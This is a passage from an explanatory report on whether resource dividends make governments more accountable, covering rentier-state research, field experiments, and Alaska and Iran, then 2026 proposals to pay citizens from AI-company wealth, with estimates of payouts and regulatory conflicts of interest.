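Five cases support these conclusions only weakly. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases also differ in other ways. Alaska has a saved fund, but it also has a stable currency, federal courts and no blockade of its ports, while Iran, which relied on current revenue, faced repeated sanctions and then a war. If Iran had saved its oil money abroad in 2010, sanctions might have frozen the fund, and its households could have ended up no better off.

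## Whether payments strengthen or weaken citizens' hold on government

Alaskans voted heavily against a smaller dividend in 1999, but officials reduced it after 2016. Iran's payment lost its value without a vote. In both places the money reaches the government first, and citizens depend on officials to pass it on. Many political scientists think governments with income like this have little reason to listen to the public, and some researchers have proposed dividends as a remedy. In experiments, people seem to watch public money more closely when they have paid it in tax or believe some of it is theirs, which supports part of that proposal. There is much less evidence that governments then behave better.

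### The rentier-state argument

In *Politics of the resource curse*, the political scientist Michael Ross traces the idea of the rentier state to scholars of the Middle East, who revived the term in the 1970s to explain the region's oil-producing governments. Hossein Mahdavy published the first modern study, mostly about Iran, in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited an influential volume in 1987.

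The argument starts from the difficulty of collecting taxes. Suppose a government needs $1 billion a year and taxes a million people $1,000 each to raise it. If a fifth of them hide their income, move away or refuse to pay, the government loses $200 million. Forcing everyone to pay is expensive, so it may be cheaper to offer something in return, such as courts, roads or a say over spending. If the government instead earns the $1 billion by selling oil, it keeps the full amount even when a fifth of the population refuses to cooperate.

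*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) describes the historical version of this argument. When European rulers began to tax their subjects systematically, the subjects demanded representation and resisted paying until they got concessions.

In this account, oil money weakens citizens in two ways. The government no longer needs their cooperation, and citizens have less reason to care how it spends money they never held. A dividend might make people care more, but it is harder to see how it would make the government need their cooperation.

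Iran itself fits the theory poorly. In 1979, nine years after Mahdavy's study, a revolution overthrew the shah's government, although it was earning far more from oil than it had in 1970. This shows that people can bring down a government that hardly taxes them, though one revolution does not disprove a general tendency.

### Oil and democracy across countries

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross found at least some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and buy support, they could spend more on security forces, and their countries could grow richer without the social changes that usually help produce democracy.

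Countries with oil may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil, which can make comparisons between them misleading. For example, a country with weak courts, no industry and a dictator in 1930 might invite foreign companies to drill because it has little else to sell. By 1980 it might depend on oil and still have a dictator. Someone comparing it with Denmark could wrongly conclude that oil caused a dictatorship that existed before the drilling.

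Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals and measured democracy with the Polity score, a standard rating. In eight of the countries, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19, the two rose and fell together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. When they analysed 163 countries together, higher oil income went with more democracy.

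Andersen and Ross (2014) reran this analysis with the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the relationship had changed around 1980. There was almost no oil production to study in most of the years since 1800. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

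Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers, the others were five times as likely to become democracies.

Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the data on the 53 countries. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster. For example, if the average score of oil states rose from 20 to 30 while that of other countries rose from 35 to 60, oil could be holding the oil states back even though their average had risen. This objection does not apply to the analysis of 163 countries, which included countries without oil and allowed for worldwide changes over time. The result of that analysis reverses when it allows for a break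 around 1980.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case for the years since 1980, but the effect they estimate is modest and depends on the date of the break. If oil income rises by about $2,600 per person, the Polity score is 1 point lower after five years with a break in 1980, and 4.7 points lower with a break in 1984. They think these estimates are too small because they average dictatorships, which oil seems to keep in power, with democracies, which it doesn't seem to harm. They concede that they cannot prove that state control of oil caused the change. In one of their simplest comparisons, six of the eleven long-standing oil producers are on the Persian Gulf, so something else about that region could explain part of the gap, although their full analysis allows for regional trends in democracy.

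Other work also suggests that oil does most harm where a government is already unaccountable. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies but made some dictatorships more autocratic. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites an exception, Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

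This pattern is reassuring for places like Alaska, which was a democracy before it had much oil money. But these studies measure how much resource income a country or its government has, not how much the government passes on to citizens. Haber and Menaldo's data also end in 2006, before Iran or Mongolia began paying nearly everyone. So the studies cannot show whether a dividend would have made any of these governments more accountable.

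### Paying the money out and taxing some of it back

In 2006 Martin Sandbu proposed that governments credit each citizen with a personal share of resource income and then tax part of it. Todd Moss and colleagues at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, later argued for a similar plan they called "oil to cash". Under it, the government would pay everyone regularly and tax the payments like other income.

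Suppose a government earns $1,000 of oil income per person, pays it all to citizens, taxes the payment at 30% and spends the $300 on schools and roads. Financially, this is the same as paying everyone $700 and keeping $300. Sandbu expects people to see the two differently because of the endowment effect, the tendency to care more about losing something one has than about missing out on something of equal value. People would feel robbed if an official stole $300 they had held and paid in tax, but if the official stole $300 of oil money that never reached them, they would only have missed a gain they may not have known about.

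The proposal assumes that people watch how the government spends money they feel they own, and also money they have paid in tax. These are separate claims that could lead to different policies. If a feeling of ownership is enough, a government could pay people their share, or just tell them how large it is. If paying tax is what matters, people have to notice the tax, so quietly withholding 30% before sending the money would do little to increase scrutiny.

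Taxing a dividend may not work like taxing a wage. Sandbu himself reasoned that the endowment effect is likely with money people have earned, and people don't earn a dividend. Ross found in a 2004 study that pressure for democracy came from high taxes relative to the services people received, not from high taxes alone. A person who receives $1,000 and pays back $300 is still $700 better off, so if Ross is right, the dividend could make people more tolerant of a bad government.

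The most serious doubt about taxing dividends is whether it would give residents leverage over the government. A farmer who hides part of a harvest from the tax collector deprives the ruler of revenue. But a government that can subtract $300 from the next payment loses nothing when a resident refuses to pay $300 of tax on a dividend. The tax would make residents feel like taxpayers without giving them the power that led rulers to bargain with taxpayers. A law could require the government to pay the full dividend first, but this would help only if the government could not ignore the law the way Alaska's legislators have ignored their dividend formula.

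### Money that people pay in tax

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports the first experiment designed to test whether taxes make citizens more demanding than windfalls do. In the three months before the 2010 election for district head in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages. One group paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard what share of its budget came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard what share came from windfalls.

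Paying the tax seems to have made people more critical without making them more politically active. People in the tax group were 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget. Participants could also send a postcard with their opinion of the district head, and the tax group was 6 points more likely to use it to express dissatisfaction. But they were no more likely to send a postcard at all, or to say they would take part in politics in other ways.

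Paler also gave half of the participants, chosen at random from both groups, information on how the district actually spent its money. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 percentage points as a result. The effect was about as large among people who had just heard that the money was a windfall as among the taxpayers, and the information moved them to act at least as much. This is useful for oil-rich governments because publishing clear accounts is much easier than creating a new tax system. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that other researchers reproduced seven of the eight claims in Paler's analysis using the original data and code.

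Paler's result did not hold in Ghana and Uganda. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, in *Taxation without Representation?*, gave large representative groups in both countries the chance to sign petitions and donate money in support of scrutinising public revenue. About half did so, but participants were no more likely to act when the revenue came from taxes than when it came from oil or foreign aid.

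One possible reason is that most people in poor countries pay tax mainly through the prices of what they buy. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020), several of the same researchers argue that less visible taxes such as VAT create much less popular pressure than direct ones. If they are right, taxing a dividend would increase that pressure only when people received the full amount and then had to hand some of it back.

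The most realistic test took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched its first citywide campaign to collect property tax, and randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. Collectors went door to door, registered the owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the neighbourhoods they visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

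Weigel then recorded who came to public meetings with officials and who submitted an evaluation of the government to a drop box in the city centre. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to do either, which implies a rise from about 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time, so it required much more than answering a survey. The effect showed no sign of fading an average of eight months after the tax collection.

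Participation was associated with being registered as a taxpayer, and residents who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who did not. This counts against the endowment effect as an explanation, because under it the people who paid should have been the most demanding. Weigel thinks bargaining is the best explanation. Most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or a more open government in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained that the government was ignoring erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

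That question makes sense only if the government needs something from the person asking it. Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods had not paid, and the government wanted them to. Paying a dividend also involves registering the whole population, as Alaska and Iran have done, but people who register to receive money have nothing to withhold from the government. The Congolese experiment is therefore good evidence for the rentier-state argument, but it does little to show that a dividend would solve the problem.

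The result may also not last. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) points out that many residents had never before received a demand for property tax, and that participation could fall as they get used to paying. Weigel's main results concern what citizens did and believed, not whether the province then built better roads.

### Money that people believe is theirs

Paler's tax seems to have worked partly by making people feel that the district budget belonged to them. In *Owning It*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) used a game with volunteers in Kampala, Uganda, to test whether people can develop that feeling without paying anything.

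In each round, one player, the leader, received a fund of 10 units to keep or share with the other player, the citizen. Before seeing the leader's decision, the citizen chose the smallest amount they would accept. If the leader gave less, the citizen lost 1 unit and the leader lost 4. Citizens met a different, anonymous leader each time, so punishing a stingy one cost them money and gained them nothing. The average citizen earned about three times the group's median daily wage from the game, so the stakes were real.

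The researchers changed where the fund came from and what they told the citizen about it:

| What the citizen did or heard | Comparison | Change in the smallest share the citizen would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Paid half of a 10-unit wage into the fund as tax | Fund from oil, aid or an unexplained grant | +0.42 units |
| Heard that 5 units of the oil money "belongs to you" | Oil money with no personal share | +0.44 units |
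| Heard that oil money should belong to all Ugandans | Oil money with no such message | Almost none |
| Heard that 5 units of the aid money belonged to them | Aid money with no such message | +0.40 units |

Citizens demanded between 4.3 and 5.4 units on average, depending on the version of the game, so an extra 0.4 units is a small but noticeable increase. Telling citizens their personal share of the oil money had about the same effect as a tax, even though they never held that share. Telling them that the money belonged to everyone had almost no effect.

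The reason for the effect is less certain. People who felt that more of the fund was theirs punished more, and this feeling seems to explain about half of the effect of the tax and of the personal share of aid. But hearing about a personal share of oil did not clearly increase the feeling of ownership, perhaps because the researchers measured it with a cruder question. A simpler explanation is that hearing "5 units" gave citizens a number to compare with the leader's offer. In that case, a dividend with a published formula might work the same way. An Alaskan who knows that the formula would have paid about $3,900 in 2026 can see exactly how much the state withheld, while a Norwegian has no such figure for the oil fund.

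De la Cuesta and colleagues also ran an experiment within a survey of 2,514 Ugandans in 11 districts. Some participants learned how much oil or aid money the government had received over ten years and what it could have bought for people like them. The researchers again report that the messages increased people's sense of ownership, and that people who felt more ownership put more pressure on leaders. Their main analysis covers only household heads, whom they had expected to respond most.

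A similar experiment in Peru was less encouraging. Alvarado et al. (2024) studied districts that receive a share of mining revenue, and varied the source of the local budget and how far people felt it was theirs, while keeping its size constant. They found that a feeling of ownership was easier to create over taxes than over mining money, and that people who knew little about the taxes they paid felt less ownership of them. Whether a message can replace a tax may therefore depend on the country, and a real payment might be more convincing than a message.

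Leaders can also talk in ways that discourage people from feeling that they own a resource. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil "my oil". A yearly payment to everyone would make that claim harder to keep up, unless he persuaded people that the payment was a personal gift from him.

### Voting among people who receive payments

The best evidence that cash can make people more likely to vote comes from the casino payments of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. Since 1993, researchers had been following children from Cherokee families and from neighbouring families that did not qualify for the money. The casino opened partway through the study, so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed afterwards. In *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020) matched the parents and children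 to public voting records.

The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, but they increased voting among children from poorer families once those children grew up. An earlier version, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (2018), estimates that payments averaging about $4,700 a year raised these children's turnout by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on their age and the measure of voting. The payments did not increase turnout among children from better-off families.

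The researchers found little sign that the children had simply copied their parents or moved to places where more people vote. They suggest that the money helped more children finish school on time and develop social skills, which make it easier to take part in politics later. The adults may already have formed a habit of voting or not voting.

This fits the results of the OpenResearch pilot, whose recipients were all adults. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the payments had no effect on their political participation. The study was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the turnout gap between richer and poorer Americans would suggest. Recipients' political preferences hardly changed either. If a dividend does raise turnout, the effect may take a generation to appear.

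Neither study shows that recipients watch the payer more closely. The tribe makes the Cherokee payments, but the results are for US presidential and midterm elections. A non-profit paid the OpenResearch participants. A government dividend might have an additional effect, because voters could reward or punish the people who set its size.

### What Alaskans and Iranians did

Alaskans have been less passive than the rentier-state argument implies. Their state relies largely on its fund for revenue and levies no income tax, yet they overwhelmingly rejected the 1999 plan and have gone to court over the dividend twice. People seem to notice when a policy would cost every household a known sum.

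It is less clear that the dividend has made Alaskans better at overseeing the rest of the government. Opponents of the 1999 plan agreed about the payment but not about the rest of the state budget. Defending a $1,500 dividend benefits a resident in a way that checking whether a road contract was honest does not. The dividend may even give residents a reason to resist useful public spending, since money for schools now competes directly with their payments.

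Alaskans' attention also didn't prevent the dividend cuts that began in 2016. An income tax would instead have required workers to report their earnings and businesses to collect the money, while cutting the dividend needed nobody's cooperation. Rentier-state theorists would expect this weakness, although it arose in a democracy with competitive elections.

Iran's experience counts against the fear that cash makes people docile. Nearly everyone was still receiving payments in November 2019, when a rise in petrol prices set off protests across the country. A food credit in January 2026 failed to calm another wave of protests. But by then the payments were worth only a few dollars a month, so these protests aren't evidence of what a generous dividend would do. The closest evidence is from 2010, when petrol prices rose far more than they had before the 2007 riots, but families could draw about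 $45 a month per member from the same day. The cash probably helped keep people quiet, but it did so by making a specific loss easier to accept, not by buying general loyalty.

Fear of unrest gave Iranians some power over the payment, since it probably helped to deter governments from abolishing it. That power came from the threat of protest rather than from taxes, and it could not protect the payment's value from inflation. People may protest when the price of petrol triples overnight, but it is much harder to organise a protest each time inflation takes another 2% off a monthly payment.

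None of these studies tested whether a universal dividend makes a government more accountable. The experiments in Indonesia, Uganda and Congo measured what citizens felt or did, and none of them paid a dividend. The voting studies involved real payments, but not from the governments that people were electing. Alaska and Iran have paid dividends, but each is a single case, and there is no similar place without a dividend to show how its government would have behaved otherwise.

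A convincing test would need a group of districts with resource income, half of which began paying it out to residents. Researchers would have to audit the governments, for example by counting missing funds and unfinished clinics, as well as ask residents how they felt. The payments would have to come out of the districts' own budgets, rather than from a charity as in an experiment in Kenya, and be large enough for officials to notice the loss.

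## Proposals to pay a dividend from AI wealth

By December 2026, none of the proposals to pay Americans from AI wealth had become law. The largest is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to put half of every big AI company into a public fund, which he estimates could pay each person about $1,000 a year. OpenAI has also suggested a public fund and has discussed giving the government 5% of its own shares, enough to pay each American about $6 a year. Both plans depend on profits that many AI companies have not yet made.

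### Sanders's bill

Sanders first announced that he wanted every American to own part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Fortune (2026). The bill he introduced on 18 June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 4825), is much broader. Its tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots.

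Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, so half of the company would supply only 6% of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from other companies, probably including chipmakers and the AI divisions of large technology firms.

Companies would pay the tax by issuing new shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and issues another 100 to the government's fund. The company is still worth $1,000, so each of the 200 shares is now worth $5. The company pays no cash, but the old shareholders' stake falls from $1,000 to $500, and the fund owns the other $500.

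Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also require a company to issue matching shares to the fund whenever it later gave shares to investors or employees. If a company worth $10 billion, half owned by the fund, raised $1 billion from new investors, it would be worth $11 billion and the fund's half would rise from $5 billion to $5.5 billion. The new investors would own $1 billion, so the earlier private owners' stake would fall from $5 billion to $4.5 billion.

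A tax on existing shares cannot discourage the investment that created them, as long as investors believe the tax will not be repeated. The continuing part of Sanders's tax could discourage new investment, because it makes each new round of fundraising more expensive for a company's owners. AI companies are raising very large sums and would probably borrow more instead. A company with $190 million in AI sales would also have a strong reason to stay below the $200 million threshold.

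Companies that run both AI and other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them, so that the government would receive half of the AI business only. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. Because the fund would receive half of each class of shares, it would hold half of the votes in each company, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one without support from at least one other shareholder.

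The public seems to like the idea. In a June survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Support could fall in a real campaign, because people often agree with a proposal in a survey before they have heard the arguments against it.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Sanders would then have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, and President Donald Trump would still have to sign it.

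### OpenAI's fund and its offer of shares

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in long-term assets across AI companies and the broader economy, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, including people who own no shares. OpenAI conceded in the paper that the gains from AI might concentrate in a few firms like itself.

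OpenAI left the details to policymakers and the industry, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press criticised the fund for relying on vague mechanisms. The criticism is fair, because the plan settled neither the fund's size nor its source of money.

A possible source of money for a dividend emerged in the summer. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had been in talks with the White House for over a year about donating shares to an investment fund for the public. In July, The Irish Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the Trump administration a 5% stake. OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could give similar stakes, but Universal Asset Owners found no sign that any of them had agreed.

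Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were at a very preliminary stage and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), an essay that criticises public stakes in AI companies, says the Washington Sun later reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately denied such a plan.

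The shares might go to individuals instead of a fund. Axios reported that the government could put them into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children it launched on 4 July 2026. The venture capitalist Brad Gerstner campaigned for the law that created the accounts and founded a charity that supports them, according to Fortune (2025).

Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said she would give one SpaceX share, then worth $165, to the Trump Account of each of more than 2 million children (Hoffman 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). A gift like this is quick and needs no new tax. But it is a single transfer of wealth, so it produces a regular income only if the company pays dividends, and children born later get nothing unless someone gives again.

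### Amodei's essay and the White House

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan that relies more on taxes. He argued that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale, many workers would probably need long-term income support. He said the government could fund a universal basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give everyone their own investments. In a separate paper, Anthropic had suggested giving priority in such accounts to people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

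Amodei's basic income is a response to possible job losses, whereas Sanders wants to start paying now. No bill based on Amodei's essay had emerged by December.

Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance also indicated that the White House would support owning AI shares, as Schena notes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to lead AI policy at the White House, objected that nationalising AI would merge the state with the companies and could lead to mass surveillance, according to the Chinese-language article *An American "AI Dividend for All"?* (Bao, 2026).

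When TIME asked Trump in October about a public stake, he said, "I might." His administration has already bought into companies. Schena counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. But no rule reserves the income from these holdings for the public, and the administration has made little progress on the sovereign wealth fund that Trump proposed in February 2025.

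### How much each plan would pay

A simple formula gives the size of a dividend from any fund:

Payment per person = value of the fund × payout rate ÷ number of people

For Sanders's fund, 5% of $7 trillion divided among 340 million people is about $1,030 each per year. The table applies the same 5% to other funds.

| Fund | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
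| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of every company that Sanders's bill covers | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| A fund that could pay $12,000 each | $82 trillion | $240,000 | $12,000 |
| Alaska's fund, per dividend recipient | $91.9 billion | $153,000 | $7,660 |

The second row assumes that these companies are worth $14 trillion in total, based on a value of $7 trillion for half of them. Even if all of them matched OpenAI's offer, the payment would be only about $100 a year.

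Alaska's fund holds more than seven times as much per person as Sanders's proposed fund would. Norway's holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. AI companies are worth far more than Alaska's oil fund, but the United States would have to divide their value among 340 million people.

Sanders's bill would also let Congress spend the money on health care, education and housing, so residents might receive much less than the full 5%, as Alaskans do. Alaska's $1,000 dividend takes up 15% of the state's withdrawal. If Congress gave residents the same share, each American would receive about $150 a year.

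Paying everyone $12,000 a year, the amount OpenResearch's pilot paid, would cost $4.1 trillion a year. That is about a third of the almost $12 trillion that Prospect says American workers earned in 2024. A fund that owned half of the companies would be worth $82 trillion only if the companies were worth $164 trillion, nearly 12 times their current value. They would reach that value in about 26 years if their shares rose by 10% a year faster than inflation.

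If investors paid $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, companies worth $164 trillion would also have to earn about $8 trillion a year, more than two-thirds of what American workers earned in 2024. Profits that large are possible if AI replaces much paid work around the world, since the companies sell to customers everywhere, but they are hard to imagine otherwise. So a dividend large enough to live on would probably become affordable only after many people had lost their wages.

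### Where the cash would come from

Under the bill, no payout may "require the sale" of the fund's shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends companies pay shareholders, but he acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable.

Profitable technology companies also pay out little, because they reinvest most of their earnings. Cameron calls a 5% payout "an order of magnitude larger" than the usual cash return on technology shares. If that return is about 0.5%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. The promised $1,000 would require companies to pay out ten times as much.

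If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, a yearly dividend of 5% of its value would use up the whole profit and leave nothing for new chips or research. The commission could instead require smaller dividends that increase as profits grow, which seems more realistic, but the payments would then start far below $1,000.

Sanders's fund would face a trade-off between money and control in its early years. Cameron argues that the government has to choose between the two because it can spend the value of its shares only by selling them, but an owner who keeps the shares still receives dividends. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, it could pay about $1,000 per person from the start, and its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. The remaining shares might still be worth more than the original stake if prices rose fast enough, but the commission could no longer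 block a decision alone.

The tax could also lower the value of the shares. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and investors would pay less for companies if the public might use its half of the voting shares to hold them back. If the tax and the commission reduced share prices by 30%, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion, and a 5% payout would be $720 per person.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, promises that the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses if the companies lose value. The government would not lose any money it had paid in, but if share prices halved, the fund's value would too, and households that had come to rely on $1,000 would get $500.

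### How AI profits differ from oil rent

Unlike oil, much of the AI business can move. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a foreign company that takes over an American AI company as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business remain in the United States. This would stop most companies from moving on paper, but it wouldn't stop founders from setting up a new company in another country to avoid the tax. AI also depends on some things that are hard to move, such as data centres and customers. Axios mentions a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. A government could charge such a tax on sales to its own residents wherever the company was based.

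Oil companies in Alaska knew before they drilled that they would owe the state royalties, but AI investors put in their money without expecting to give up half of it. They might demand higher returns in case the government took another share. Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that companies trained AI on humanity's knowledge. That argument applies as much to writers and musicians in Lagos and Seoul as to Americans, but the bill would pay only people in the United States.

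Governments can measure oil income more easily than AI income because they can count barrels and look up the price. An AI company's profit depends on how it spreads the cost of its chips over time and on its deals with other companies. Prospect describes a 2025 arrangement in which the chipmaker Nvidia invested $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. It is hard to tell how much of the resulting revenue reflects demand from outside the deal.

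Taking shares avoids part of this problem, because the government only has to count them, but it would still have to decide which companies were covered. Under the bill, businesses would report large purchases of AI products to the tax authorities so that officials could check whether sellers had reported their sales honestly. The threshold would be $25 million, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Splitting up companies would be harder. A search engine that uses AI to answer questions is arguably both an AI business and an ordinary one, and 90 days is a short time to separate them.

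Competition is a more serious threat to AI profits than to oil rent. Nobody can copy Prudhoe Bay, so companies with cheap oil keep earning more than it costs to produce, but a rival can train an AI model that does the same work as an existing one. Suppose an AI company charges $10 billion for a service that costs $4 billion to provide, and a competitor offers it for $4.5 billion. The first company has to match that price, and its profit falls from $6 billion to $0.5 billion. Customers save $5.5 billion, but if a fund owned half of the company, its share of the profit would fall from $3 billion to $250 million.

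The public would still gain from cheap AI, though mostly in proportion to how much of it people used. If models become cheap, the profits may go to whoever sells chips or electricity, so a fund can protect itself by owning the whole supply chain. Sanders's bill covers chips and data centres as well as models. OpenAI's proposed fund would be safer because it could also own companies that use AI, and those companies would benefit from lower prices.

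AI profits are concentrated in a few companies, which makes them easy to collect in a few countries and nearly impossible to collect in others. The United States could tax much of the industry through a small number of companies. Prospect reports that seven technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory chips that AI needs, a senior presidential official has suggested a "citizen dividend" from the industry's extra profits. A country with no such company would have to buy AI shares with its own savings or tax sales to its own residents, who would then be funding their own dividend.

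### Who would set the payment each year

Alaska's constitution protects its fund but not its dividend, and most of the AI proposals would protect neither.

| Proposal | Payout rule | Protected capital | Who sets the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Up to 5% of the fund's average value in that year | Payouts cannot force a sale of shares | Congress, every year |
| OpenAI's public fund | Returns to citizens, at no agreed rate | Not settled | Not settled |
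| A donated 5% stake | No final terms, according to The Free Press Journal | Not settled | Probably Congress |
| Shares in children's accounts | None, because each child owns the shares | The child's ownership | Nobody, after the gift |
| Amodei's taxes on companies and capital gains | No specific formula | No fund | Congress, through tax and spending laws |

Sanders's office says the bill would guarantee that the gains from AI improve everyone's lives, but the text only says that 5% of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated". In American law, this means that Congress may spend the money but must pass another law to do so. Without that law nobody would be paid, and Congress could write it to spend all of the money on something other than payments. Alaskans have been in almost the same position since the 2017 ruling on their dividend.

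The 5% limit is also set by ordinary law, so a later Congress could raise it, allow the sale of shares or close the fund. Protecting the principal as firmly as Alaska does would take an amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

Payments would also be much less steady than in Alaska, because the bill would average the fund's value over one year instead of five. If the fund's value halved and stayed there, the authorised payment would halve by the first full year after the crash. Under a five-year average, it would fall by only 10% in the first year that counted the lower value. Congress would also have to vote on 5% of an average before that average could be calculated. Alaska avoids this by leaving out the latest year. Both problems would be easy to fix.

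The rule against forced sales would protect the shares in Sanders's fund, but it would also keep all of the fund's money in AI companies for as long as the commission wanted to keep its votes. Alaska's fund, by contrast, has spread its money far beyond oil.

People own the shares in individual accounts, so legislators can't cut the payment in a yearly budget vote. But a family that needs cash may sell its shares and lose the future income from them. Taxes on AI companies would raise cash at once, which accounts or a new fund might not, but the payment would then depend on current revenue, as did the payments that failed in Mongolia and lost their value in Iran.

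### A regulator that owns the companies

A government that owns AI shares loses money when it restricts AI companies. Axios raised this problem about OpenAI's offer because the White House was then deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Prospect suggests that Altman may see 5% as a low price for protection against regulation. It points to Norway, which has done a lot for the environment at home but keeps issuing licences to drill for oil and gas, including in the Arctic. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) adds that a government with a large stake has an incentive to make sure the companies never fail.

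How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. If a safety rule lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, or about $85 billion, a fund with 5% of the company would lose $4.3 billion. That is about $13 for each American, and if the fund paid out 5% a year, each person's payment would fall by about 60 cents a year. Few voters would object to a safety rule for that reason. If a rule lowered the value of all the companies in Sanders's plan by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's payment could fall by about $100 a year, which politicians would find harder to ignore.

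Supporters can reply that governments already have a financial interest in the industries they regulate. The US government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and many governments restrict cigarettes despite earning a lot from them. This answers the objection well for a small stake but less convincingly for a large one, because corporation tax comes from the whole economy, and no household receives a yearly cheque that shrinks when the government regulates tobacco.

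Sanders's bill bars commissioners from owning AI shares, requires them to publish how they vote, and lets the directors they appoint put public safety ahead of profit without being sued for it. These rules would help keep the commissioners honest, but the conflict of interest would be strongest among members of Congress and the president, who write the safety laws and answer to the people receiving the money. The ban on bailouts covers only money in the fund, so Congress could still rescue a failing AI company with other money, and half of the benefit would go to the public's own shares.

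Owning half of every competitor could also weaken competition. If two AI companies cut their prices to win customers from each other, a fund that owns half of both loses income from both, so it would earn more if they competed less. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rival companies, but the commission could obey that rule and still do nothing if the companies stopped competing.

The government would have less reason to protect AI companies if it sold most of its AI shares and bought a broad mix of investments, as Norway does with its oil money, because a safety rule that hurt one company would then barely change the payment. The fund would lose the votes that Sanders wants the public to have, and the government would have to control AI through laws, as it does with other industries. Cameron thinks it should do that anyway, since passing a safety law does not require owning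 the companies.

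## Which findings hold if AI replaces much paid work

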